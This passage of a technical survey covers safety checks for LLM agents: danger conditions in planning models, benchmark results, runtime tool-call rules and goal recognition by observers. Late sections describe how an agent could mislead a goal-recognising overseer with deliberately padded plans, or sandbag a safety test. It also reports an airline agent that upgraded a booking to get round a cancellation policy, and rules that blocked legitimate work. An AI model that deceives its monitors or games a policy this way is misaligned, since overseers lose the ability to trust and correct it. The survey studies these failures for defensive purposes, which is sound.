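A precondition on delete_logs would rule out the same plans, but it would write the user's false belief into the agent's model. A conditional effect leaves the action possible and marks it as harmful, which distinguishes plans that fail from plans that succeed but do damage. The same format can also allow minor dangers, by setting the limit above zero, or give credit for actions that reduce danger, such as cleaning up a spill.

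Once the rule exists, a planner can search for plans that keep the counter at zero, and the optimal one is the three-step plan the user had in mind. If nobody wrote the rule, all three plans pass and, as with a missing precondition, nothing indicates that the rule is missing.

### How often language models plan dangerously

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, DESPITE, to measure how well language models avoid dangers that nobody has pointed out to them. It has 12,279 robot tasks, drawn from household task collections, a database of social norms and records of injuries treated in US emergency departments. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. The robot can reach the goal by leaving the knife on the table or by shutting it in a drawer.

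The language model receives the task in PDDL, including facts such as child_near(table), but does not see the danger counter or its conditions. A program then runs the model's plan in the version that includes them. The program always gives the same plan the same verdict, which is not guaranteed when another language model acts as judge. The rules still depend on judgement. A language model wrote the tasks, automated planners confirmed that each had both a safe and an unsafe solution, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks.

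The study uses three main measures:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal, whether or not it does harm.
- Safety (S) is the share for which the plan reaches the goal and triggers no danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share for which the plan triggers no danger when the program makes every action's preconditions true before running it.

Safety intention measures whether a plan avoids danger, even if the plan would not work. Suppose a model plans `copy_logs`, `delete_logs` without first attaching the drive. The plan is not feasible, so it does not count as safe. To compute safety intention, the program sets `mounted` to true, as if the drive were attached. The copy then makes `archived` true and the deletion triggers no danger, so the plan counts as avoiding danger.

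Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks, chosen because a panel of seven models had found them difficult. The rates therefore do not represent typical tasks.

| Model | F | S | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
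| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 51.4% | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous plan on about 28%. The dangerous share is 28.3% in the paper's abstract and 28.7% in its body. The larger figure probably includes the 0.4% of tasks without a valid plan, since that is the exact difference between the two. The share of tasks with a valid but dangerous plan would then be 28.3%.

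Among the 18 open models (3 billion to 671 billion parameters), feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, while safety intention rose by only 4.5 points. The second figure may be slightly too low, because the program skips actions that the task does not define. A weak model that writes only undefined actions therefore triggers no danger and gets credit for avoiding it. However, the measure matched human judgement on all 50 plans that the researchers inspected, so a large distortion is unlikely.

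Across all 23 models, safety was roughly the product of the other two measures, S ≈ F × SI. The product is a few points too high for middling planners. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without reasoning, it is 24%, while measured safety is 19%. One likely reason is that the safe plan typically has one more action than the dangerous one, which gives a weak planner another chance to make a mistake.

### Whether better planning brings safer planning

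If safety is the product of the share of tasks a model can solve (F) and its safety intention (SI), better planning increases both the share of tasks it completes safely and the share it completes dangerously, which is roughly F × (1 − SI). For example, if safety intention stays at 50%, a model that goes from solving 20% of tasks to solving all of them raises both shares from 10% to 50%. In DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning raised the share of safe plans from 19% to 56%, and also raised the share of plans that work and do harm from 32% to 43%. Llama-3.2-3B produces almost no harmful plans that work, because almost none of its plans work.

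Dangerous plans become rarer only if models' safety intention rises faster than their ability to produce working plans. Three proprietary reasoning models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 71% to 81% on safety intention, while every open model scored between 38% and 57%. Neither reasoning nor proprietary training alone explains the gap, since DeepSeek's reasoning version reached only 57% and GPT-5.1 without reasoning reached 54.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the combination matters, but the companies publish too little about their training to test this. The researchers ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and later models may do better.

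Even the safest model, GPT-5, had trouble with dangers that involve breaking a social norm, such as invading someone's privacy or interrupting a church service. It planned safely on 87% of tasks with physical dangers and 64% of tasks with normative ones. Normative tasks have shorter solutions on average, so the difficulty lies in recognising the danger.

A robotics benchmark leaves several questions open about agents like the one cleaning the disk. Every task has a complete formal description and a safe solution, so the benchmark does not test what a model does when the description is vague or the only way to the goal is harmful. The models also planned alone, without the planners and validators of a hybrid system. The benchmark covers only the dangers that arise when robots work around people, and an agent that handles knives carelessly might still be careful with databases. The scores also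 do not distinguish between a model that overlooked a danger and one that noticed it and went ahead, and these two faults would need different remedies.

### Checking the tool calls of software agents

A program can check a software agent's tool calls without a planning model, because it can read their names and arguments. For example, a rule for the maintenance agent could allow a call to `delete_logs` only if an earlier call successfully copied the same logs. This rule works like the danger condition, but it uses the record of past calls instead of the fluent `archived`.

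In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) write each such rule as a trigger event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Their system stopped unsafe code in over 90% of test cases.

Rules of this kind matter most where the tools do not enforce a policy. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's written policy forbids. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of a GPT-4o-mini agent's failures left the database in a wrong state without an error message. They wrote four checks that read the database before each change and either allow the change or reject it with a reason. With these checks, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce most of the policy, similar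 checks brought no improvement.

The researchers also compared every blocked change with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a block as wrong if the reference solution made the same change. This audit included a fifth candidate rule, on basic economy tickets.

| Rule | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 70 | 20 |
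| Respect the limits on basic economy tickets | 15 | 3 |
| Keep the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |
| Respect the baggage allowance | 2 | 40 |

A program applies a badly written rule as exactly as a good one, and the baggage rule mostly obstructed legitimate work. This problem gets worse when a language model writes the rules. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model turn written policies into rules for tool calls. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never start. Yu and colleagues' compiler checks for such defects, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer.

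With the remaining rules in force, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks, with no loss of task success on either. On a set of 16 banking tasks, the share completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with so few tasks this difference could be due to chance. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The rules block this payment because they allow payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history.

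A rule can also block too much because the program lacks the information to apply it correctly. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded runs of agents, including runs in which an attacker had hijacked the agent with planted instructions. One rule forbids any destructive action without earlier approval. When an agent called a confirmation tool before deleting an entry, the rule correctly raised no alarm. But most of the recordings contain no approvals, and in those the rule flagged every deletion. In one collection, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. For banking, they flagged 97.4% and 79.2%, since harmless banking tasks also move money. These figures show what the rules would have blocked, but nobody reran the agents to see whether they would have found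 another way to finish.

### Finishing the task after a block

Agents often fail to recover after a check blocks one of their actions. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models on airline and retail tasks, with a language model checking each action against the policy. The checker caught up to 94% of the forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they succeeded in at most 21% of cases. The checker was not a formal rule, and the system let the agent's last proposal through after three rejected attempts, so the results provide little evidence about how accurate formal rules are. But an agent still has to recover when a formal rule blocks it. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, an agent failed one task in all five attempts because it kept getting the same rejection.

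Checking the whole plan in advance can help prevent harm. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise, refuse". Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the language model receives the reason and revises the plan. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look up the next permitted step in the plan.

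With Claude Opus 4.6, this raised the share of airline tasks completed without a violation from 52% to 88%, and the share of retail tasks from 46.5% to 90.4%. On long tasks with files and terminals, the share rose only from 11.6% to 18.6%. The unguarded agent completed 30.2% of those long tasks if violations are ignored, so the rules may have kept the agent from finishing some of them.

He and colleagues report no violations in 207 tasks with any of four models. However, the monitor blocks every call that would break one of their 98 rules, and they counted only violations of those rules. The result therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the agents did no other harm. The monitor was also essential, since GPT-5.4-mini obeyed all the rules in only 80% of cases on the airline tasks when it had a checked plan but no monitor. This was partly because an agent can depart from its plan.

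*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), found that run-time checks provide guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a task. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the field's nine main claims, mostly because each rests on one or two studies. They see the bottleneck as specification, which means turning what people want into correct formal rules.

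### Harms that nobody listed

The main objection to all these methods is that they miss any harm that no rule describes. Suppose the remote bucket in the disk-cleaning task is open to the public. The plan copy_to_bucket, delete_logs then publishes the company's logs, but the danger counter stays at zero because archived is true when the agent deletes them. To catch this, whoever wrote the model would have had to think of adding both a new fluent, such as bucket_public, and a danger condition on copy_to_bucket.

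An agent can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. In one of the airline tasks, a customer wanted to cancel a booking that did not qualify for cancellation. An agent without safeguards upgraded the booking to business class, which qualifies, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, though the benchmark gave the agent full credit. Their monitor would have stopped this run because the agent never checked whether the customer had already flown. But their two cancellation rules would allow the same workaround if the agent made this check and looked up the booking again after the upgrade.

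A list of rules can miss many hazards. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. A person reviewing the rules would have found little to correct, despite the hazards the rules missed.

Defenders of explicit rules reply that people can audit a list and extend it. Reddy and colleagues' audit identified the baggage rule as the one to revise. They checked whether a rule covered each clause of each policy, which took a few hours per domain, and they corrected and added rules when they examined the results. Programs can do part of this work. In *MANTRA* (2026), a solver compares the rules with a model of the tools and returns a sequence of calls on which the two conflict, so a person can see which is too strict or too lax. In *Progent* (2025), a solver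 determines whether a changed set of rules permits any call that the old set blocked. None of this is possible with a language model's own judgment of danger. DESPITE can measure how often that judgment fails, but no one can tell from the model which dangers it will miss next.

The reply is stronger for faulty rules than for missing ones, because a faulty rule leaves evidence, such as a legitimate change that it blocked, while a missing rule leaves none until the harm occurs or someone thinks of it. Comparing the rules with a written policy helps only if the policy mentions the harm, and policies leave out much that people take for granted, such as that a delivery robot should not interrupt a church service. Language models are also worst at recognising this kind of danger, so they may fail to supply the missing rules if asked to draft them.

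Another option is to list what the agent may do. The policies in *Sapien* (2026) allow a tool call only if it and the earlier calls form the beginning of a permitted sequence. This blocks any action that nobody considered, harmful or not. The system by He and colleagues has a similar strict mode, which allows only the calls in the checked plan. If a customer asks to cancel one booking and look up another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup. A list of permitted sequences can also contain a harm that nobody noticed. If it includes copy_to_bucket followed by delete_logs, the agent can still publish the logs.

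## Inferring an agent's goal from its actions

A rule can block an action only if someone thought to write the rule, but an observer who can work out an agent's goal can step in before the agent reaches it. Goal recognition is meant to make this possible by inferring the goal from observed actions. It is the reverse of planning, which starts from a goal and looks for actions that achieve it.

A goal recognition problem consists of a planning model without its goal, a set of candidate goals, a sequence O of observed actions, and a prior probability P(G) for each candidate G, which expresses how likely the goal seemed before the agent did anything. The observer may have missed some actions. A plan therefore fits the observations if it contains them in the right order, whatever else it contains in between. The solution is a posterior probability for each goal, which follows from Bayes' rule:

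P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

The constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood, P(O | G), is the probability of seeing these actions from an agent with goal G, and estimating it is the hard part.

Suppose an administrator watches the maintenance agent without having seen its instructions. The candidate goals are {space_free} and {space_free, archived}, and the administrator considers them equally likely at first. The agent's first action is mount_archive.

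### Comparing the costs of plans

Ramírez and Geffner derive the likelihood from the costs of two plans for each candidate goal: the cheapest plan that includes the observations and the cheapest plan that avoids them. The cost difference is

Δ(G, O) = c(G, with O) − c(G, without O).

They assume that a plan becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises, and that the cheapest plan of each kind outweighs all the others. The likelihood is then

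P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

If the two plans cost the same, the likelihood is one half. It approaches 1 when avoiding the observed actions would cost much more than including them, and 0 when including them would cost much more. The parameter β sets how strictly the observer expects the agent to keep to low-cost plans. Masters and Sardina (2017) explain in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that a β above 1 penalises even slight detours, while a β between 0 and 1 suits an observer who doubts that the agent is rational.

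The table shows the calculation for mount_archive with β = 1.

| Candidate goal | Cheapest plan with mount_archive | Cheapest plan without it | Δ | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {space_free} | mount_archive, delete_logs (cost 2) | delete_logs (cost 1) | +1 | 0.27 |
| {space_free, archived} | mount_archive, copy_logs, delete_logs (cost 3) | copy_to_bucket, delete_logs (cost 4) | −1 | 0.73 |

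With equal priors, the second goal has probability 0.73 / (0.27 + 0.73) = 0.73. Attaching the drive is wasted effort for an agent that only wants free space, but it saves money for one that also wants an archive. If the agent then runs copy_logs, the difference for the first goal rises to +2 and the second goal's probability to 0.86.

These probabilities depend on the observer's assumptions. After mount_archive alone, the second goal has probability 0.62 with β = 0.5 and 0.95 with β = 3. The prior matters even more. If nine out of ten earlier jobs on this server asked only for free space, the second goal has probability 0.23 with β = 1, and the administrator should still expect the agent to delete the logs without archiving them.

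An ordinary planner has no option for requiring or excluding observed actions, so Ramírez and Geffner write the observations into the planning model. In the example, mount_archive gets an extra effect that makes a new fluent, seen_mount, true. The planner then solves each candidate goal twice, once with seen_mount added to the goal and once with its negation. If copy_logs is observed next, it gets a conditional effect that makes seen_copy true only if seen_mount already holds, which preserves the order. Each new observation requires two more runs of the planner per candidate goal.

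Some actions carry no information about the goal. Every plan for either candidate goal contains delete_logs. If that is the first action the administrator sees, both probabilities stay at 0.5, because the agent might have copied the logs unobserved. If the administrator knows that no action came before it, and the model includes the fluent that records whether the logs still exist, then the second goal has become impossible and the first gets all the probability. But by then the agent has already destroyed the only copy. Goal recognition can prevent harm only if the actions before the harmful one reveal the agent's goal.

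Assuming that the lowest-cost plans outweigh the rest also introduces errors. Suppose a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one of them contains the observations. An agent choosing among them at random would produce the observations a quarter of the time, but the formula gives a likelihood of one half because it compares only the best plan that contains the observations with the best plan that doesn't.

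Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six domains. In one, a hacker attacks up to 20 servers, and the observer must determine which of 15 combinations of break-ins, vandalism and theft the hacker intends. With an optimal planner and only 10% of the actions observed, the true goal was always ranked first, but on average 1.8 goals tied for that place. When at least 50% of the actions were observed, the true goal always ranked first without ties. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds did as well in this domain when at least 30% of the actions were observed, taking about five seconds per problem. But in a domain where the agent stacks lettered blocks into one of 20 words, the same fast planner never ranked the true word first with 10% of the actions observed, and did so in only 73% of cases with all of them observed. Because the method compares plan costs, a planner that misses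 the lowest-cost plan can reverse the result.

Masters and Sardina propose a faster calculation for agents that move through a known map. They subtract the cost of the best plan overall, which the observer can compute once in advance, instead of the cost of the best plan that avoids the observations. They prove that the two versions agree whenever the observed path is a detour. The versions can differ when the observations lie on an optimal plan, as mount_archive does for the second goal. In that case, the faster calculation gives a difference of 0 instead of −1, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.65.

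### Counting unavoidable steps

Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, avoid running a planner for every observation. They use landmarks, which are facts or actions that every plan for a goal must include at some point. The observer computes the set L(G) of landmarks for each candidate goal once, and then only has to count. With action landmarks, the score of a goal is

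score(G, O) = (number of landmarks in L(G) that the observer has seen) / (number of landmarks in L(G)).

The method chooses the candidate goal with the highest score, though several can tie. A refined version gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. Pereira and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier methods, and much higher speed.

In the disk-cleaning task, this method cannot distinguish the two goals. For both {space_free} and {space_free, archived}, delete_logs is the only action that every plan contains. mount_archive is not a landmark for the second goal, because the agent could use the bucket instead. Both goals therefore score 0 out of 1 after mount_archive and 1 out of 1 when the agent has finished. Counting facts instead of actions separates the goals temporarily, because archived is a landmark of the second goal only. After copy_logs,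 the scores are 0 and 1/2, but they tie again once the agent deletes the logs, because every landmark of both goals then holds.

The cost comparison separates the goals because it counts wasted effort. An agent that only wanted free space would have no reason to attach the drive. Landmarks measure progress towards a goal and don't count steps that lead elsewhere. They work best when there are few ways to reach each goal. If the server had no bucket, the second goal would require both mount_archive and copy_logs, and it would lead by 1/3 to 0 after the first action.

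### Language models as observers

Language models might be better suited to recognising goals than to planning, because recognition only requires judging which candidate goal best explains some actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested this idea on four domains: stacking blocks, identifying what a student is doing on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with dock robots. The number of candidate goals ranged from 2 on the campus to about 20 for the blocks. Each language model received the planning model in PDDL, the candidates and between 10% and 100% of the agent's actions. It had to give the candidates scores that added up to 1 and name the highest-scoring candidate or candidates.

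The next table compares the results with 10% and with 100% of the actions observed. Accuracy is the share of problems in which the true goal was among those the recogniser returned. A recogniser could reach perfect accuracy by returning every candidate goal, so the researchers also measured spread and precision. Spread is the average number of goals returned. Precision divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned.

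| Recogniser | Accuracy | Spread | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% → 98.8% | 1.3 → 1.2 | 39.4% → 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% → 96.9% | 4.9 → 1.3 | 27.6% → 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% → 78.5% | 4.6 → 1.3 | 14.9% → 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% → 44.8% | 4.1 → 1.8 | 16.4% → 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% → 24.5% | 0.1 → 0.3 | 3.0% → 23.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, seems to beat the landmark method when evidence is scarce, but it does so by naming almost five goals at a time. Its precision is lower than the landmark method's until nearly all the evidence is available. Qwen 3.5-9B named less than one goal on average because it often returned an empty or unusable answer.

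Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge about the domain and fails to use the evidence, since its accuracy is the same with 10% of the actions visible as with all of them. Accuracy was lower in between, dropping to 32% with 30% of the actions visible. The conclusion is a little too strong, however, because GPT-4o named fewer than half as many goals with all the actions visible as with 10%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, picking the same number of goals at random would have succeeded about a third of the time with 10% of the actions and less than a fifth of the time with all of them. GPT-4o's lead over chance therefore grew, though far less than the other recognisers' did.

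When all the actions are visible, a program can find the goal without guessing by executing the actions in the planning model and checking which candidate goals hold in the final state. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time of the experiments, still missed the true goal in 21% of these problems, and in 46% of those with dock robots, where plans had about 52 actions. In one blocks problem, it was given every action but derived the wrong final stack. These are errors in tracking the state, a task that a validator performs exactly.

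The prompt asked for scores before reasons, which may also have hurt the models' performance, because a model that does not reason before answering had to score the candidates before comparing them. Gusmão and colleagues chose this order deliberately and did not test the reverse, so its effect is unknown, but the amount of text each model produced suggests that the order matters. GPT-OSS-20B generated between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, presumably mostly reasoning before the scores, whereas GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. Some of the gap between the models may therefore reflect how much they reasoned. Reasoning alone was not enough, since Qwen produced even more text than GPT-OSS.

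The prompt also did not explain that the sequence could be missing actions. Some models found that an action's preconditions did not hold and drew the wrong conclusion. GPT-OSS once gave all candidates the same score for this reason, and Qwen labeled a sequence impossible and refused to answer.

An administrator could not have relied on GPT-4o's stated reasons to catch its mistakes. The model justified one set of scores by claiming that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, although several did. It also tended to favour the first candidate in the list. By contrast, a planner's cost difference comes with two plans that anyone can check.

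### Hypotheses from a language model, probabilities from a program

Bayesian inverse planning is cognitive scientists' term for inferring a person's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would make the observed actions sensible. This method needs a list of hypotheses and a likelihood for each action, which researchers used to write by hand for every new situation. In recent systems, a language model supplies both and a program applies Bayes' rule, dividing the work as hybrid planning systems do.

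For the disk-cleaning task, a language model might propose three goals: freeing space, freeing space with an archive, and moving all the server's data to a new drive. It might estimate that an agent with these goals would begin with mount_archive in 10%, 60% and 50% of cases, respectively. With equal priors, the program divides each estimate by the sum of all three, which gives the goals probabilities of 8%, 50% and 42%. The third goal was not in the administrator's list, and nobody had to write a planning model to include it.

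Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built such a system, called LAIP. In one test, a person walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one that is not yet in view, finds it closed, and returns to eat Chinese food. The actions suggest a preference for Japanese food, although the person never ate any. LAIP, using GPT-4o, assigned this explanation a probability of 48.4% among 20 hypotheses. GPT-4o without LAIP assigned it 1.2% when answering directly and 11.9% when a single prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP correctly reduced the probability to 0.3%.

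In a second test, the results correlated with those of an ideal observer for all seven language models when a program computed the posterior exactly, but for only three when the language model computed it from the same likelihoods. GPT-4o did about equally well either way, so the benefit of using a program for this calculation may disappear as language models improve. GPT-4o gained more from estimating the likelihood of each action under each hypothesis separately.

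LAIP considers a fixed number of hypotheses of a fixed kind. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model also decides whether the explanation needs only a goal or beliefs and observations as well. The system starts with the latest action and a small model of the person's mind. If the resulting probabilities are too evenly spread, it adds another mental variable or an earlier action and recalculates. Across five benchmarks about people in stories and videos, AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone.

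This stopping rule depends on the system's certainty, so if the language model never proposes the true goal, the system can still become confident in a wrong one and stop. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and that its likelihoods can be wrong when several hypotheses are similar.

Using a planner to compute the likelihoods makes them less dependent on the language model's intuition. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a PDDL model from a description of a scene. An inverse-planning program then inferred the agent's goals, beliefs and preferences from its movements. In a task about a student looking for a food truck, the system's estimates of the student's beliefs correlated at 0.80 with human judgements. When Gemini did the inference itself from the same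 PDDL model, the correlation was 0.03. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, reached 0.52 on this task and did about as well as the combined system on several puzzles with keys and doors. The study measures agreement with people, who can be wrong about an agent's goal.

A generated planning model can also distort the inference without any visible error. Suppose the language model omits the precondition that the drive must be attached for copy_logs. Attaching the drive is then useless for both candidate goals and adds 1 to the cost of each. Both cost differences are +1, so the agent's first action no longer favors either goal, and the probability of {space_free, archived} falls from 0.73 to 0.5.

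### Language agents under observation

In the studies described so far, the observed agent was a person or a program that follows plans. A language agent may behave less regularly. The most detailed evidence comes from Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments, in which GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

The cost comparison would give the wrong goal a high probability if applied to one of those runs. Suppose the candidates are "reach the goal square" and "get the key and reach the goal square", and fetching the key adds four moves. The cost difference for the first goal is +4, which gives a likelihood of about 0.02 with β = 1. Every plan for the second goal includes the key, so its likelihood is 1. With equal priors, the observer would be 98% sure that the agent wanted the key, although the agent's instructions didn't include that goal. An observer who saw many runs would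 do better, because the agent ignored the key in the other 83%.

This attribution might not be entirely false. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully suppress the association. If so, the agent has a weak tendency to collect keys, which doesn't fit naturally in a list of candidate goals because it is neither a goal in the sense of a planning model nor a random mistake.

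When a locked door made the key necessary, the agent reached the goal every time, and rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference to its performance. But its moves became less accurate in larger grids and in grids with more walls. In the most maze-like grids, only two thirds of its moves were optimal.

To find out why the agent made wrong moves, Arghal and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. For each square of the grid, a probe predicted whether the model represented it as a wall, an open square, the goal or the agent's own position. The predictions were right for roughly 70% to 75% of squares. The resulting map was imprecise, but its most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones.

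On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. Many of these errors would therefore make sense for an agent that pursues the right goal but is slightly wrong about where things are. In the most maze-like grids the share was only 37%, so most errors there need another explanation.

This evidence has weaknesses. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can match a blurred map by chance. The researchers also altered the activations to see whether the agent's moves would change. The moves changed only when they altered all layers of the network at once, so the experiment does not show that the agent uses the map the probe recovered. Finally, the probe locates the square that the prompt labels as the goal, and a model could represent that square accurately while trying to reach another one.

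Other probes were trained to predict the agent's plan directly from its activations. One used activations recorded just before the agent answered and predicted the next move correctly in 66% of cases. The best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7%. This is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but too low for an observer to anticipate what the agent will do several steps later.

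The grid agent could move in only four directions, and it saw the whole grid. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang et al., 2025) tests a system called ROTE in a setting closer to everyday use, where language agents do chores in a simulated house with 19 tools. In ROTE, a language model writes several short Python programs that could have produced the agent's actions so far, such as one that collects toys and puts them on chairs. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to programs that match the observed actions, and predicts the next action by running the most likely ones. It predicted the agents' next tool significantly better than a language model answering directly, a model trained to imitate the agents, and AutoToM.

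ROTE treats the agent as following a routine, so it doesn't need to assume that the agent pursues a goal efficiently. This may suit language agents whose behaviour comes partly from habits learned in training, like the grid agent's attraction to keys. However, ROTE predicts actions and does not identify goals. Jha and colleagues argue that a distribution over programs representing such routines serves much the same function as inferring beliefs, but they leave open whether the programs correspond to how people think about others' minds. For oversight, predicting the next tool call is more useful when that call is itself harmful than when the harm comes from a long series of ordinary calls.

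### Mistakes, missing goals and deception

An incompetent agent can look like one with a different goal. Suppose the maintenance agent wants to archive the logs but forgets to attach the drive. It runs copy_logs, which fails, then overlooks the error message and runs delete_logs. If the observer's log contains only successful actions, this agent looks identical to one that never cared about the archive. The failed command is the best evidence of what the agent wanted, but the standard definition of goal recognition excludes it because every observed action must belong to a valid plan.

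A lower β makes the observer more forgiving of mistakes but weakens the evidence from the agent's competent actions. It also cannot correct for a false belief that makes the agent systematically underestimate what some actions require. An observer who doesn't know the agent's beliefs may be unable to identify its goal from behaviour at all.

Leaving the true goal out of the list of candidates causes a different error. Pereira and colleagues define the problem so that the true goal is always in the list, but the posterior probabilities add up to 1 even when it isn't. Suppose the agent attaches the drive only because another program needs it, so its goal is {mounted}. Every plan for that goal contains mount_archive, so the goal has a likelihood of 1. If the administrator adds it to the list with an equal prior, its posterior probability is 0.5, and the probability of {space_free, archived}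 drops from 0.73 to 0.37, because the earlier figure was correct only for a list of two goals.

Adding candidate goals does not solve this, because almost any action is perfectly explained by a trivial goal that consists of the action's own effect. Without priors that make such goals unlikely, they would be inferred every time. Someone has to judge which goals are plausible, and there may be little experience to guide that judgement for a new kind of agent.

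An observer can at least notice when no candidate goal fits. Suppose the agent takes five actions, each costing 1, that help with neither freeing space nor archiving. The cost difference is +5 for both goals, so the posterior probabilities stay at 0.5 each. But both likelihoods fall to 0.007, a sign that the agent is doing something not on the list. The observer loses this warning if the recogniser reports only probabilities that add up to 1, as Gusmão and colleagues required of their language models.

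The hardest case is an agent that takes the observer into account, though this can be helpful. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes how a robot can choose plans that make its goal clear to a human teammate. The robot uses a goal recogniser as a model of the observer and prefers actions that set its true goal apart from the alternatives. In the disk-cleaning task, an agent with the goal {space_free, archived} could start with copy_to_bucket instead of mount_archive. The whole plan would cost 4 instead of 3, but after the first action Ramírez and Geffner's formula would give the true goal a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.73, because an agent that only wanted free space would be even less likely to choose the bucket, given its cost.

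An agent can also exploit this calculation to mislead an observer. If it only wants to free space but wants the administrator to believe otherwise, it can attach the drive first and then delete the logs. This raises the plan's cost by one unit and leaves the administrator 73% confident, just before the deletion, that the logs will be safe. Because the administrator assumes the agent is rational, they take the extra effort as evidence that it needed the drive. Arghal and colleagues raise the same concern about language agents: a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, whenever doing so is useful to it. The simulated hackers in Ramírez and Geffner's tests followed optimal plans and did nothing to hide their intentions, so the good results don't show how well the method works on agents that hide theirs.

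Some signals are harder to fake than others. The deceptive agent could raise the administrator's confidence to 0.86 by also running copy_logs, but doing so would put the logs in the archive. An administrator who worries about deception should give little weight to easy preparations, such as attaching a drive, and check that the copy exists before allowing the deletion.

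## Finding what the user wants when the instruction rests on a false belief

An agent can also treat what its user says as evidence about the user's goal, but the user may be wrong about the agent. In the disk-cleaning task, the user did not mention the archive because they wrongly believed that delete_logs requires the logs to be archived first. An agent that takes the request literally deletes the only copy of the logs.

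Faulty instructions appear to be common. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real coding sessions and judged about 47% of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. In their example, a user sees an error about a missing module and asks the agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program runs in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it changes nothing. Agents recognised the problem and adapted their actions in only 19.1% of the flawed cases. This figure excludes agents that only asked for clarification, although asking can be the right response.

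### Reading the instruction in the user's model

Much research on misspecified objectives deals with the difficulty of writing a reward function, which scores what an agent does or brings about. Mechergui and Sreedharan avoid this difficulty by studying planning tasks with simple goals and predictable actions, and find that misalignment remains. Whatever a user provides, whether a goal, a demonstration or a plan, reflects what the user believes the agent can do. The agent therefore has to work out what this information means in the user's model of the task before using it in its own.

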